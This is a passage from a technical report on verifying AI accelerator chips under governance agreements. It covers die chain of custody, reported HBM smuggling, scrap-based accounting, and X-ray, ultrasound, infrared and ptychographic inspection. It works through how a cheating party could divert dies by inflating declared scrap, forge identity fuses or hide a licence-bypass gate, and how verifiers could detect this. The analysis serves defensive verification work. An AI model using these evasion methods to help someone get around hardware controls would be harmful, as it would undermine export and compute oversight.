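| Module and enclosure outside | Network traffic, power draw and some memory reads; can block connections | Any supplier both sides accept | Easy to detach without an enclosure | Easiest | About 2 to 4 years, including on existing chips |

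## Controlling assembly, where a die can be swapped

Wherever a governance feature sits in the package, verifying it depends on what happens between the foundry and the finished module. Shared masks are evidence that the foundry printed the feature on every compute die in a batch, but not that those dies, and no others, went into the packages the prover presents.

*Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?* (Samuel, 2026) lists the points where a chiplet changes hands. The design goes to a manufacturer, the dies leave the foundry, someone loads keys and firmware into them, an outside firm assembles the package, and a system builder takes delivery. An attacker at one of these points may not need to change the circuits, because new firmware or altered settings in one-time fuses can do the same damage. Samuel writes for Cadence, which sells security circuits for chiplets,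 and gives no cases or test results, so the list is useful as a checklist but doesn't show how often anything goes wrong.

### Before bonding

Testing begins while the dies are still on the wafer. A machine presses a card of fine needles onto each die, runs a test program and stores the result in a wafer map, a grid showing whether the die at each position works. Many manufacturers also give each die an identity code at this stage by blowing a pattern of fuses that records its lot, wafer and position.

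To substitute a die here, someone would have to exchange the whole wafer. The needles fit only one pad layout, so a wafer of a different product would fail at once. A wafer with the same layout and slightly different logic is harder to catch. The tester loads strings of bits into the die and compares the output with values computed from the approved design, so altered logic should produce wrong output wherever the test reaches it. This is a good defence against a thief or a bribed technician, but not against the designer, who writes the test program and can write another to match an altered die.

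Dicing separates the dies from the serial number on the wafer's edge. At first they stay in their original positions on a sheet of tape, so anyone with the wafer map can still identify them. A machine then moves the good dies into trays or reels, and after that a bare die is identified by its fuse code, which nobody can read without powering the die. Unless the maker has also marked the back of each die, a substitute in the tray looks the same as its neighbours, and counting the dies won't reveal the swap.

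Bare dies also keep well in storage. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million accelerator dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that this "die bank" sustained its production through 2024 and 2025. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several Huawei chips, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has previously used shell companies to place orders. If it did so for these dies, TSMC could have tracked every die correctly and still recorded the wrong customer.

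A verifier who starts counting dies when an agreement takes effect needs an inventory of those already in storage. A substitute die can enter storage at any time, and ordinary stock control would detect it only if it changed the total.

An HBM stack reaches the packaging plant with its base die already bonded, so an inspector there is too late to see which base die went in. If Nvidia's plan for a uniform base die goes ahead, TSMC would send base dies to the memory makers and get them back inside finished stacks. The base die, which might carry the governance feature, would then make two more journeys and pass through another factory.

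### From bonding to shipment

The machine that places a die on the interposer uses cameras to line up reference marks on both. A die with a different bump layout would fail to connect. An HBM stack also has to be level with the logic die beside it, because a stack much taller or shorter than its neighbours would cause trouble in later steps. JEDEC recently raised the height limit for a stack from 720 to 775 micrometres, according to Patel and colleagues.

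A substitute therefore needs the right outline, height, bump pattern and electrical interface. A standard HBM stack from another maker has all of these, and a second version of a compute die from the same designer would too, so the placement machine would accept either.

After placing the dies, the assembler fills the gaps under them with a hard resin called underfill and moulds more resin around them. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the dies go onto a whole wafer of interposers, which the plant then cuts into modules and mounts on substrates. Anyone planning a swap at the plant would find it easier to load the wrong die into the placement machine than to detach and replace a die after bonding. Moulding matters to a verifier because it hides the sides of the dies, and afterwards nobody on the line has an ordinary reason to inspect them individually.

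Final test powers up the finished package and catches dead dies, slow links and missing memory. If the test program also reads the identity codes and compares them with the placement machine's log, it catches mix-ups and careless substitutions, but misses a substitute that returns the code of the die it replaced. The same test is a convenient time to record electrical fingerprints for comparison in a later inspection.

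The whole package is the easiest thing to swap during shipment. A thief can replace an accelerator with another of the same model, and the server will still start normally. The serial number on the lid is weak evidence of identity, because someone can remove the lid and laser-mark a new one.

### What the joint allows

Solder can be remelted, so a soldered joint is reversible in principle, and repair shops routinely replace whole packages on circuit boards this way. Replacing a die attached with microbumps is much harder because the bumps are far smaller and more numerous, underfill surrounds them, and the dies above them are thin enough to crack.

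Some arithmetic shows how much harder it is to put a stack on than to take one off. If each of the 16,148 microbumps under a replacement HBM4 stack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to connect, the chance that all of them connected would be

0.9999¹⁶¹⁴⁸ ≈ 20 per cent.

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 it would be about 85 per cent. These rates are illustrative. The real odds at a given rate are better, because many bumps carry power and have duplicates, and the interface includes some spare data lanes. But the failure rate is surely higher on a used interposer with old resin on it than on a clean production line.

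Someone who only wants the memory has to keep just one stack working, but replacing a stack in a working accelerator also requires keeping the interposer, the compute dies and the other stacks working. A mistake ruins a product worth tens of thousands of dollars. Public reports of people taking packages apart describe removal for resale, which is the easier half of a swap.

Hybrid bonds have no layer between the dies that can be melted to separate them. The manufacturer presses the polished surfaces together and heats them, which fuses the oxide layers and makes the copper grow across the boundary. Pulling the dies apart after that tends to break the silicon. The joint is weaker before heating, and manufacturers can sometimes separate a misaligned pair of wafers and try again, so a swap would have to happen before then. This conclusion is based on how the bond forms and on factory practice,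 not on tests of what a well-equipped state laboratory could do with a few specimens it was willing to lose.

In a package like AMD's MI300X, compute dies are permanently bonded on top of I/O dies, so the verifier can concentrate on the period before bonding. But if the wrong die is bonded underneath, it stays there, and an inspector cannot lift off the die above to check it. The assembler also cannot replace a faulty die after bonding, so the die bonded to it has to be scrapped too.

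Most HBM will not gain this protection soon. Patel and colleagues report that memory makers postponed hybrid bonding from HBM4 to HBM4E, and that JEDEC's decision to allow taller stacks weakened the case for it. The stacks also attach to the interposer with solder-type joints. In Nvidia's B300, according to TechInsights, Micron's memory connects through a grid of micro-pillars, small copper posts that normally have solder tips.

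### The memory packages built for recovery

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced HBM to China. The restriction did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, which the department judges by the processor's performance. Patel, Nishball and Xie claimed in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (16 April 2025) that companies were using this gap. They wrote that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, was supplying memory to the Taiwanese chip-design firm Faraday, and that the packaging company SPIL was putting it beside a cheap logic die. Buyers in China could then remove the memory, and the packages seemed to be designed to make this easy.

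The support for these claims is uneven. As evidence of the trade, the article shows a chart of CoAsia's revenue, which rose sharply just after the controls took effect. It introduces the claim about easy removal with "We think" and shows no opened package. In August, Patel and colleagues repeated the story as fact without new evidence. The revenue later returned to normal, so in September they said they believed the trade had stopped. Revenue can rise and fall for many reasons, so it is weak evidence that the trade started or stopped.

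Later accounts mostly trace back to the same firm, SemiAnalysis. Grunewald and Akula (2026), who work on export controls at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that companies "reportedly" carried out the scheme, and they cite SemiAnalysis for the view that it had ended.

Faraday denied the story the next day. *智原遭外媒曝華為繞過制裁取得HBM 公司急重訊澄清*, by the journalist 高, reproduces the company's notice, in which Faraday called it a false rumour that it had helped customers remove HBM and ship it to Huawei, and said it had no direct or indirect business with Huawei. Faraday did not address in the notice whether it had sold packages containing HBM to other Chinese buyers, which SemiAnalysis had described as technically legal. Faraday's president went further and told the Taipei Times that "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

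A separate report by the news outlet The Information on 2 November 2026 makes that hard to believe. According to SBS's summary of it, *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*, smugglers pair Samsung and SK hynix memory with weak processors, and workshops in China separate the two, with a high failure rate. A broker said a stack of HBM3E now sells for about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if none of the stacks worked.

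But the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and, as TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out, gives no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Together, the accounts make it likely that people recover working memory from packages, but they don't show how many packages assemblers have built for that purpose.

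A verifier therefore can't treat a moulded package with a lid as a seal in itself. How firmly it holds depends on choices the assembler makes, perhaps on the prover's instructions, that aren't visible from outside. A package built for recovery could look like an ordinary processor to a buyer, a customs officer or a verifier.

According to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), brokers also sell memory removed from old Nvidia accelerators. This may matter more for governance than the purpose-built packages, because the old accelerators' packages were not made to be easy to open. If the report is right, ordinary assembly does not stop a motivated workshop from removing a stack.

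Grunewald and Akula want the Commerce Department to warn chipmakers and assemblers to look out for orders of HBM in packages that make removal easy. A verifier could also specify the joints and underfill, then check samples. Packaging engineers already shear dies off test units to measure how strongly they are attached. If the sampled dies came off at much lower force than in the approved design, the verifier would have reason to stop treating the rest of the batch as sealed.

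### Following each die into a package

Since the verifier cannot confirm a package's contents from the package alone, it needs a record that begins at the foundry. The foundry would give the verifier the wafer maps and identity codes at wafer test, before anyone knows which units the inspectors will choose. At bonding, the assembler would log which die went into which package. The verifier could then use any package's serial number to look up which wafer each logic die came from and its position on that wafer. An HBM stack also has a serial number, which the processor can read through the stack's test port.

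However, a designer who makes an altered die can blow its fuses to match an approved die's codes. Checking the record will reveal mixed-up trays at the plant or a swap by a thief who cannot program the fuses, but detecting a prover's second version of the die requires stronger identification.

Samuel proposes that chiplets leave the factory locked, so that each new owner has to prove its identity cryptographically before it can load firmware or keys. This would make chiplets stolen on the way between two honest companies less useful. The lock cannot cover a plain interposer or a memory die, which lack the necessary circuits. It also protects the owner from outsiders, whereas a governance agreement has to consider an owner who cheats.

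Dies can travel between plants in numbered containers with tamper-evident seals. A base die would need this protection on the way from the foundry to the memory maker and again, as part of a stack, on the way to the assembler. A seal can't show whether the right dies were loaded, so somebody independent has to watch the loading or test a random sample on arrival.

In witnessed bonding, the verifier monitors the last step at which a die is still uncovered. An inspector could not keep up with the machines, so the verifier would want its own code reader and camera at the point of placement, with records that the plant cannot edit. For a feature on the compute die, the verifier needs to watch only two placements among the 74 dies in a GB100. For a feature in the base die, the equipment has to be at the memory maker. Packaging plants guard their processes closely, and a company such as TSMC, which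 handles competing customers in the same buildings, would probably accept a code reader more readily than a camera that records everything.

### When the count balances and dies are still missing

Records of individual dies also allow a material balance, a check that everything the plant received is accounted for. The number of compute dies that arrive should equal the number in shipped packages, plus those in store and those scrapped. Nuclear inspectors run the same check on uranium. Dies are easier in one respect, because a plant can count them exactly, whereas measurements of uranium powder have some error.

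Scrap is the entry that an outsider finds hardest to judge, because honest plants lose very different amounts. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from unnamed sources, puts the share of usable HBM3E stacks at 20 to 30 per cent for the Chinese memory maker CXMT and around 70 per cent for SK hynix. Small changes in one step add up. In the simplified model that Patel and colleagues use, a process that gets each layer right 99 per cent of the time yields

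0.99⁸ ≈ 92 per cent for eight layers, and 0.99¹² ≈ 89 per cent for twelve.

At 98 per cent yield per layer, the yield of a twelve-layer stack falls to 78 per cent. Attaching finished stacks to the interposer causes further losses. *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) quotes an analyst who lists high scrap costs among the drawbacks of TSMC's CoWoS, but plants rarely publish their scrap rates.

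Outside estimates often leave scrap out altogether. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's 2.9 million TSMC dies were enough for 800,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, which use one die each, and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. The sum is

800,000 + 2 × 1,050,000 = 2,900,000,

so no die is lost in assembly. That is fine for a rough upper limit. A loss of 5 per cent would take away 145,000 dies, and an outsider who knew only the number of finished chips could not tell a loss of that size from a hidden store.

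This example uses invented numbers. A package holds two compute dies, eight HBM stacks and a small licensing chiplet, and the compute dies have no governance features of their own. In one month the assembler receives 10,000 compute dies that passed wafer test and ships 4,500 packages. What the assembler declared and what actually happened are as follows.

| Compute dies (invented figures) | Declared | True |
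|---|---|---|
| In 4,500 shipped packages | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| In store | 200 | 200 |
| Scrapped | 800 | 500 |
| Diverted | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The declaration balances. The 300 diverted dies are enough for 150 accelerators without the licensing chiplet, and the only trace is a declared scrap rate of 8 per cent when the true rate was 5. If experts tell the verifier that anything from 4 to 9 per cent is normal, the declaration passes. The more uncertain the verifier is about scrap, and the larger the plant, the more dies could be diverted. At a plant that handles 8 million compute dies a year, the same three percentage points would come to 240,000 dies, or 120,000 accelerators.

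A balance for the other parts helps a little, because the 150 hidden accelerators need 1,200 memory stacks, which should leave a gap in the HBM account too. But the prover can buy stacks elsewhere. At the black-market price of $4,000 each, 1,200 stacks would cost $4.8 million, a small sum for a state.

Asking to see the scrap works much better. Suppose the plant has to keep every scrapped die, and the verifier picks 10 of the 800 entries at random. Only 500 of the dies exist, so the chance that the plant can produce all ten is about

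(500 ÷ 800)¹⁰ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

Small thefts are harder to find this way. If the plant had diverted 30 dies and declared 530 as scrap, a verifier who asked for a sample of ten would miss the theft about 56 per cent of the time, and would need to ask for around fifty to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

The prover's best response is to fill the scrap bin with dies that already failed at the foundry. If the foundry printed 13,000 dies to get 10,000 good ones, sending 300 of the 3,000 rejects to the assembler would make the bin look full. Identity codes and wafer maps defeat this, because a reject's code traces to a position that the map already lists as failed. Some dies may be too damaged to report their codes, so the verifier would have to limit how many unreadable pieces it accepts. The accounting also has to begin with the wafers and include the destruction of the rejects.

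Even a complete count of dies does not reveal a one-for-one swap. If the prover puts 300 altered dies into packages and takes away 300 approved ones, the numbers received, shipped, stored and scrapped all stay the same. The verifier has to find the altered dies by examining packages, or find the approved ones somewhere they should not be.

### Repair

A die can be swapped even after a package leaves the factory in good order, because accelerators regularly fail in service, many with failed memory, and go back to manufacturers and repair firms. The whole module is normally replaced, which gives a prover two opportunities. It can report a working accelerator as dead and keep it, or it can send back a package containing a different die after what is recorded as a repair.

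Supervised repair closes both if the verifier treats a returned package like a new delivery. Only listed workshops would do the repairs, and they would read every package's identity codes on arrival and departure. A replacement would get its own entry before it went into service. Dead packages would join the scrap account, and an inspector would watch their destruction, because an operator who kept them could salvage spare memory stacks and, if only one stack had failed, working compute dies.

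The verifier also needs to know which changes are physically plausible. A skilled workshop can replace a memory stack, and it should then be able to show the old one. If a package's records list a hybrid-bonded I/O die, that die cannot legitimately be replaced under the same compute dies, so a change in its code is a reason to open the package.

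## Inspecting a finished package without opening it

Before opening a suspect package, a verifier can try to inspect it with X-rays, ultrasound or infrared light, each of which passes through some of the materials in an accelerator. The package usually still works afterwards, so the verifier can check many more units this way than by taking them apart. Engineers developed these methods to find manufacturing faults such as cracked joints. A substituted or altered die is harder to find, because a well-made substitute has no such faults.

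Which inspection methods can work depends on the size of the target. The large dies in an accelerator are roughly 10 to 30 millimetres across. The blocks on a die, such as memory arrays and link circuits, measure from about ten micrometres to several millimetres, and their arrangement is called the die's floorplan. The finest wires in a leading processor are about 15 nanometres wide. An instrument that locates every die can therefore be more than a hundred times too coarse to trace a circuit's wiring.

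### X-ray images of the whole package

A radiograph is a single X-ray picture that takes seconds to make. Silicon absorbs little of the beam, so the dies hardly appear, but solder and copper do. An inspector recognises a die mainly by the array of microbumps under it, and would notice at once if a security chiplet or a memory stack were missing. However, the picture flattens every layer into one, so the bumps of all the layers in a memory stack overlap. For that reason, Semiconductor Engineering's *Enhancing High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Reliability With 3D X-ray Inspection* recommends a three-dimensional method instead.

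Computed tomography (CT) takes radiographs from many angles while the specimen turns, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional image made of small cubes called voxels. Dreier, Nilsson and Hållstedt (2025), in *Fast and high-resolution X-ray nano tomography for failure analysis in advanced packaging*, scanned high-bandwidth memory in 30 seconds with 2.6-micrometre voxels. They then rescanned a chosen region with 600-nanometre voxels to find small voids and cracks in the microbumps.

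The quick scan is probably enough to count memory dies. A 20-micrometre bump is about eight voxels wide, and each layer of bumps joins two dies. A stack of eight memory dies on a base die has eight layers of bumps and a stack of twelve has twelve, so an inspector could tell a B200's memory from a B300's in less than a minute. All three researchers work for Excillum, which makes X-ray sources, and they chose what to scan, but they imaged a real commercial part.

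Finer detail is harder to get from a wide, flat package. Laboratory X-ray images are sharpest when the specimen is about a millimetre from the source and the detector is far behind it, but a package 50 millimetres wide cannot turn edge-on in that gap. Few X-rays would get through it edge-on even if there were room. ZEISS's *XRM vs 2.5D Laminography Techniques* describes compensating for this by taking extra images at the angles where few X-rays get through.

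The other remedy is laminography, which tilts the axis of rotation so that the beam always crosses the package's thin dimension. The detector never gets a side view, so vertical detail is less certain. Dreier and Hållstedt (2025) used laminography on a GPU wafer with HBM stacks and imaged through-silicon vias 5 micrometres wide and defects smaller than a micrometre. ZEISS sells a laminography machine for 300-millimetre wafers on the production line. A packaging plant with such a machine would already have images of each assembly from before the package was sealed, and a verifier could ask for copies as references.

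X-rays are well suited to finding a replaced memory stack, because rework is likely to leave missing bumps, uneven solder or a slight tilt. How often an inspector would spot these flaws is unknown, since the published scans were made to find factory defects, not rework that somebody was trying to hide.

The wiring between dies is harder to inspect. If a security chiplet sits on a required data path, the verifier wants to confirm that no other path exists, but the wires in a silicon interposer can be less than a micrometre wide. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, report that commercial CT instruments have a resolution of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, and say that the chip industry has no good option for quick non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres. This evidence suggests that it is feasible to trace the wires around one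 small chiplet but not across a whole interposer.

### Why hybrid bonds are fainter than solder

A microbump stands out in an X-ray image because it is a lump of metal surrounded by resin, which absorbs very little. A hybrid bond is harder to see because it joins two copper pads, each perhaps a micrometre thick, inside a layer of oxide, with more copper wiring just above and below. The beam crosses perhaps a tenth as much metal as it would in a 20-micrometre bump, and because both pads are copper, no change of material marks the boundary between the dies.

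Dreier, Nilsson and Tanaka (2026), in *High-Resolution 3D X-Ray Imaging of Hybrid Bonding*, imaged the hybrid bonds in AMD's Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a desktop processor with a memory die bonded on top. Its copper pads are 3 micrometres wide and 9 micrometres apart. They could measure individual bonds and find voids using CT with 200-nanometre voxels and laminography with 150-nanometre voxels. The CT scan took 2.9 hours and required them to laser-cut a cylinder half a millimetre wide from the chip. Laminography did not need the cylinder, and they describe it as fully non-destructive, but they had first cut out the processor and removed the circuit board behind it.

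A 3-micrometre pad is 20 voxels wide in the laminography scan but only about one voxel wide in the 30-second overview that works for solder. Confirming the joints in a package like AMD's MI300X therefore takes a verifier hours of scanning for each small region, instead of seconds for each stack.

### Ultrasound

A scanning acoustic microscope sends pulses of ultrasound through water into the package and records the echoes. Sound reflects wherever the material changes, and almost completely at an air gap, so packaging engineers use the microscope to find layers that have separated. A gap much thinner than a CT voxel can still return a strong echo. The time an echo takes to return gives the depth of the surface that reflected it.

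Sound travels through silicon at about 8,400 metres a second. At 100 megahertz, a typical frequency for this work, the wavelength is

8,400 ÷ 100,000,000 = 84 micrometres,

which is fine enough to outline a die or an unbonded patch, but too coarse for most of a floorplan. Depth is also a problem in memory stacks. If a twelve-die stack and its base die fill the 775 micrometres that JEDEC allows, each die takes up about 60 micrometres. An echo from the next joint down arrives 14 nanoseconds later, and a single cycle at 100 megahertz lasts 10, so pulses of several cycles run together. Higher frequencies separate them better but fade sooner in the package.

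A verifier would mainly use acoustic imaging to compare the bonding with an image from the day of assembly. A sound hybrid bond returns very little echo, while dies that have been partly pulled apart should return a strong one. Underfill injected around a replacement stack may also have gaps that the original did not. The verifier can't tell from either comparison which die is in the package.

### Infrared light through the back of the die

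In most accelerators the compute dies lie face down, with their circuits towards the interposer and plain silicon on top. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, where an ordinary camera sensor still has a little sensitivity. To let people inspect chips they own, the independent hardware designer Andrew Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit chips with 1,070-nanometre lamps and photographed them through the back while they were still soldered to their boards (*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, 2023). Laboratories already imaged chips through the back with a laser microscope that costs about a million dollars.

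One of his specimens was a touchscreen controller 3.9 millimetres wide. An image at 1.67 micrometres per pixel showed its data converters, memory arrays and areas of general logic. He imaged another chip, made on a 55-nanometre process, at 1.13 micrometres per pixel, which is near the limit for that wavelength. He could make out the large transistors in its input and output circuits, but an ordinary logic gate would cover only a pixel or two. Failure-analysis laboratories can get several times finer resolution by pressing a silicon lens against a polished die, but that is still far too coarse for the gates of a modern processor.

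The method scales well to a large die. An 800 mm² die at 1.13 micrometres per pixel needs about 630 million pixels, or a few dozen frames from a 24-megapixel camera with exposures of several seconds. But modern chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, according to *New X-ray world record* from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, so each pixel covers about 130 transistors. One of Petrie's security blocks, with up to 40,000 transistors, would cover about 400 square micrometres, or about 18 by 18 pixels. An inspector who knew where to look could check that something of the right size was there, though it might look much like the logic around it.

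Huang proposes pairing the pictures with a self-test, in which the chip checks its own logic and reports a checksum, rather than relying on the pictures alone. An attacker who alters the logic would need extra circuitry to forge the checksum, and if the checksum depends on enough stored data, that circuitry would be large enough to see in infrared. He roughly calculates that a few bits of stored data would be enough at 28 nanometres and that smaller processes would need more. He has not tested this on an altered chip. The argument also covers only alterations that require forging something, and the OR gate in the earlier licensing example doesn't require that.

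Most of the follow-up work has come from Huang. He has built a motorised microscope that moves across a chip and stitches the pictures together. His security chip, the Baochip-1x, comes in a package that leaves the silicon bare so that buyers can inspect it. No one appears to have published a similar inspection of an AI accelerator. Huang points out that the method works best with an open design, because the inspector then knows what each area should look like. An accelerator firm would have to give the verifier at least a floorplan, or a reference unit that both sides trust.

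### Ptychography

Ptychography is the only X-ray technique that comes close to showing the circuit itself. X-ray lenses cannot resolve the smallest features, so ptychography computes the image instead. An instrument moves the chip through a narrow beam in tiny steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps the last. At each step a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays, and an algorithm finds the structure that fits all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. The beam has to be very bright and coherent (its waves must be in step), which in practice requires a synchrotron, an X-ray source the size of a building.

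In 2024, researchers at the institute's own synchrotron, the Swiss Light Source, imaged a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation at a record resolution of 4 nanometres, which let them study individual transistors. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that was closer to what a verifier needs. The team imaged a 16-nanometre chip with ptychographic laminography, which uses the same tilted rotation as the laboratory version. They had replaced a small patch of wiring in the design file with a false pattern, and their software automatically found the mismatch between file and image. The test altered the reference rather than the chip and used a single wiring layer, but the comparison would work the same way on an altered die.

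Researchers usually call ptychography non-destructive because the specimen survives the measurement, but preparing the specimen can mean opening the package or cutting up the chip. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) explain that they first removed the packaging from an Intel processor to expose the silicon. For the 4-nanometre resolution record, researchers used an ion beam to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip. Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2022) are developing a tabletop alternative, described in *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*. They say that the chip stops working during preparation, but they call the method non-destructive because they can repeat the measurement.

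The reason for the preparation is penetration. Levi and Aeppli give a depth of about 30 micrometres for their X-rays. If that is the distance over which the beam falls to 37 per cent, a die of ordinary thickness, 775 micrometres, would let through

e^(−775 ÷ 30) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹²,

or six X-rays in every trillion. More energetic X-rays go much deeper. *BeST* (2026), which presents a new way of reconstructing such images, reports a scan of a 40-nanometre microcontroller at 12.4 kiloelectronvolts, twice the energy of the Swiss laminography experiments, with voxels of 8.8 nanometres. Even so, the experimenters exposed the die and thinned it from the back first. An accelerator die also has an interposer and a copper-filled substrate under it. For now ptychography is a way to examine a sample that somebody has already opened, where it competes with electron microscopy after delayering.

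### How long a whole die would take

Covering a single layer of an 800 mm² die once, with pixels 20 nanometres wide, takes

800 mm² ÷ (20 nm)² = 8 × 10¹⁴ nm² ÷ 400 nm² = 2 × 10¹², or 2 trillion pixels.

Imaging one layer of an 800 mm² die takes 800 million pixels if each pixel is 1 micrometre wide. A modern processor has more than 15 wiring layers, so imaging them all with 20-nanometre pixels takes at least 30 trillion pixels per die, and a GB100 has two such dies. Even 20-nanometre pixels are too coarse for the narrowest wires in those dies.

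High-resolution X-ray scans of chips can take many hours. Fonseca and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST built a laboratory X-ray microscope with a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. They took just over ten hours to scan a patch of about 25 by 10 micrometres on a 130-nanometre chip, which they had first thinned to six circuit layers. The scan that set the 4-nanometre resolution record took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the Swiss Light Source to test whether a neural network can produce a good image from fewer angles.

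The last column of the table scales each scan up to 800 mm², assuming one instrument runs continuously at the same speed per unit area.

| Scan | Resolution or voxel size | Area covered | Time | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler and colleagues, overview | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | 30 years |
| Holler and colleagues, detail | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm wide | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
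| Kang and colleagues, all 2,000 angles | 27 nm voxels | 26 × 38 µm | 11.1 hours | 1,000 years |
| Kang and colleagues, 125 angles | 27 nm voxels | 26 × 38 µm | 0.7 hours | 63 years |
| Fonseca and colleagues, laboratory source | 75–80 nm | 25 × 10 µm | 10 hours | 3,700 years |
| Physics Today, the 2024 record | 4 nm | Less than 5 µm across | 40 hours | More than 180,000 years |

Better X-ray sources will shorten these times. Physics Today reported that an upgrade of the Swiss Light Source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one. Holler (2026), in *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS*, confirms that the upgrade is complete and the beamline has new optics, but gives no new scan times for chips. Even at one hour per sample, the 4-nanometre method would need more than 4,600 years to scan a die. Fonseca and colleagues think they could have got similar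 quality in under two hours instead of ten, but at that rate a die would still take centuries.

The most optimistic published forecasts combine a brighter source with better optics for a ten-thousandfold gain. With that gain, Levi and Aeppli expect to survey a square centimetre at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours, or about ten days for an 800 mm² die. Holler and colleagues expect to image a square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours, or up to 2.7 years for the same die. Aidukas, who led the 4-nanometre work, is more cautious. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write that methods of this kind lack the throughput for large-scale inspection of microchips.

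A verifier who knows where to look has much less area to scan. Petrie's security block, at about 400 square micrometres, fits within the 1,000 square micrometres that Kang and colleagues scanned in 11.1 hours. Ten randomly chosen blocks would take 111 hours of measurement, or less than five days. That is realistic for a few opened samples, although the wiring of a 4-nanometre accelerator would need finer and slower scans than the 16-nanometre chip they used. Ruling out a decoy, however, means tracing the block's connections into the rest of the die, which again requires scanning a much larger area.

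The neural-network shortcut fills in the missing scan angles partly from general assumptions about what a circuit looks like. Kang and colleagues checked the result against a fuller scan of the same chip, but they did not check whether it preserves a small deliberate alteration. A verifier would want that test before relying on the shorter scan.

### What other parts of the package hide

In a 2.5D package like the GB100, the backs of both compute dies face upwards with no other die above them, so infrared light can reach their circuits. In a 3D stack, the upper dies block infrared light from the lower ones. In AMD's MI300X, the metal wiring of the compute dies reflects the light before it reaches the I/O dies underneath, and in an HBM stack, eight or twelve memory dies cover the base die. X-rays pass through the memory dies, but the resolutions possible on a whole package are enough to show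 the base die's vias and bumps and not its logic. A base die with a governance circuit would therefore look the same as one without it if their connections were the same.

This matters most for a feature in a custom base die, because no method described here would let an inspector confirm the die's floorplan in a finished package. The evidence would have to come from the foundry, the memory maker's bonding line, or samples that inspectors take apart.

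The infrared method may also fail on the next generation of compute dies. Chips have traditionally had all their wiring on the front. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer grinds away almost all the silicon and builds the power wiring on the back, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. Intel introduced this with its 18A process, and TSMC's version arrives with A16. A camera pointed at the back of such a die would record power wires instead of the transistors behind them, and the signal wiring blocks the view from the front. The method should work on the accelerators now being installed, because Blackwell and Rubin use older processes without backside power, but a verification regime that depends on it could stop working on their successors.

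Lids are a simpler obstacle because an inspector can remove them without touching the dies, though this breaks any seal they provided. A copper lid blocks infrared, absorbs part of the X-ray beam and weakens the ultrasound. Some designs leave the silicon bare for better cooling, but in a data centre a cold plate or heat sink still covers it. Huang inspected chips with only a camera and a lamp, but a technician would first have to shut down an accelerator and remove its cooling. An agreement could specify lidless packages, which would make spot checks quicker during scheduled maintenance.

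### What a pass means

An X-ray match means the package has the expected number of dies in the expected places, with joints like those of the reference. This is good evidence against a missing chiplet, a shorter memory stack or clumsy rework. But a second version of the compute die from the same designer would also pass if it had the same outline and bumps.

An ultrasound match shows that the layers are bonded as they were in the reference image. If that image was taken on the day of assembly, the match is some evidence that nobody has separated the dies since, but it cannot show whether the plant installed the wrong die.

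An infrared match covers the floorplan, so it rules out a die from another product and would probably expose the removal or replacement of a block more than a few tens of micrometres wide. But the light reflects mainly off the lowest metal layers, so a revision that changed only the upper wiring would look the same. A blown fuse that switches off the governance block would probably be too small to notice.

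A ptychographic match is far stronger evidence for the patch it covers, because inspectors can compare the wiring with the design file line by line, but it doesn't verify the rest of the die. Huang also warns that an attacker can sabotage transistors by changing only their doping, the trace elements that make silicon conduct, and that neither ptychography nor electron microscopy would normally reveal this. Holler and colleagues suggest using the same microscope to detect those elements by the X-rays they give off, but they report no test of this on a sabotaged chip.

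The hypothetical licensing package from earlier would pass inspection by the three methods that work on a sealed unit. At 100 transistors per square micrometre, the six-transistor gate that lets the accelerator bypass its licence covers about 0.06 square micrometres, or one-twentieth of the area of a pixel in Huang's sharpest image.

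## Opening a sample of packages

To find an alteration as small as the bypass gate in the licensing example, a laboratory has to open the package, strip the compute die layer by layer and compare each layer with a trusted layout. This destroys the accelerator, so a verifier can only test a sample this way and has to infer the state of the rest.

### From sealed package to bare dies

Before opening a package, the laboratory photographs its markings, reads its identity codes and runs the accelerator, because none of this will be possible afterwards. It also takes X-ray images, which show where to cut.

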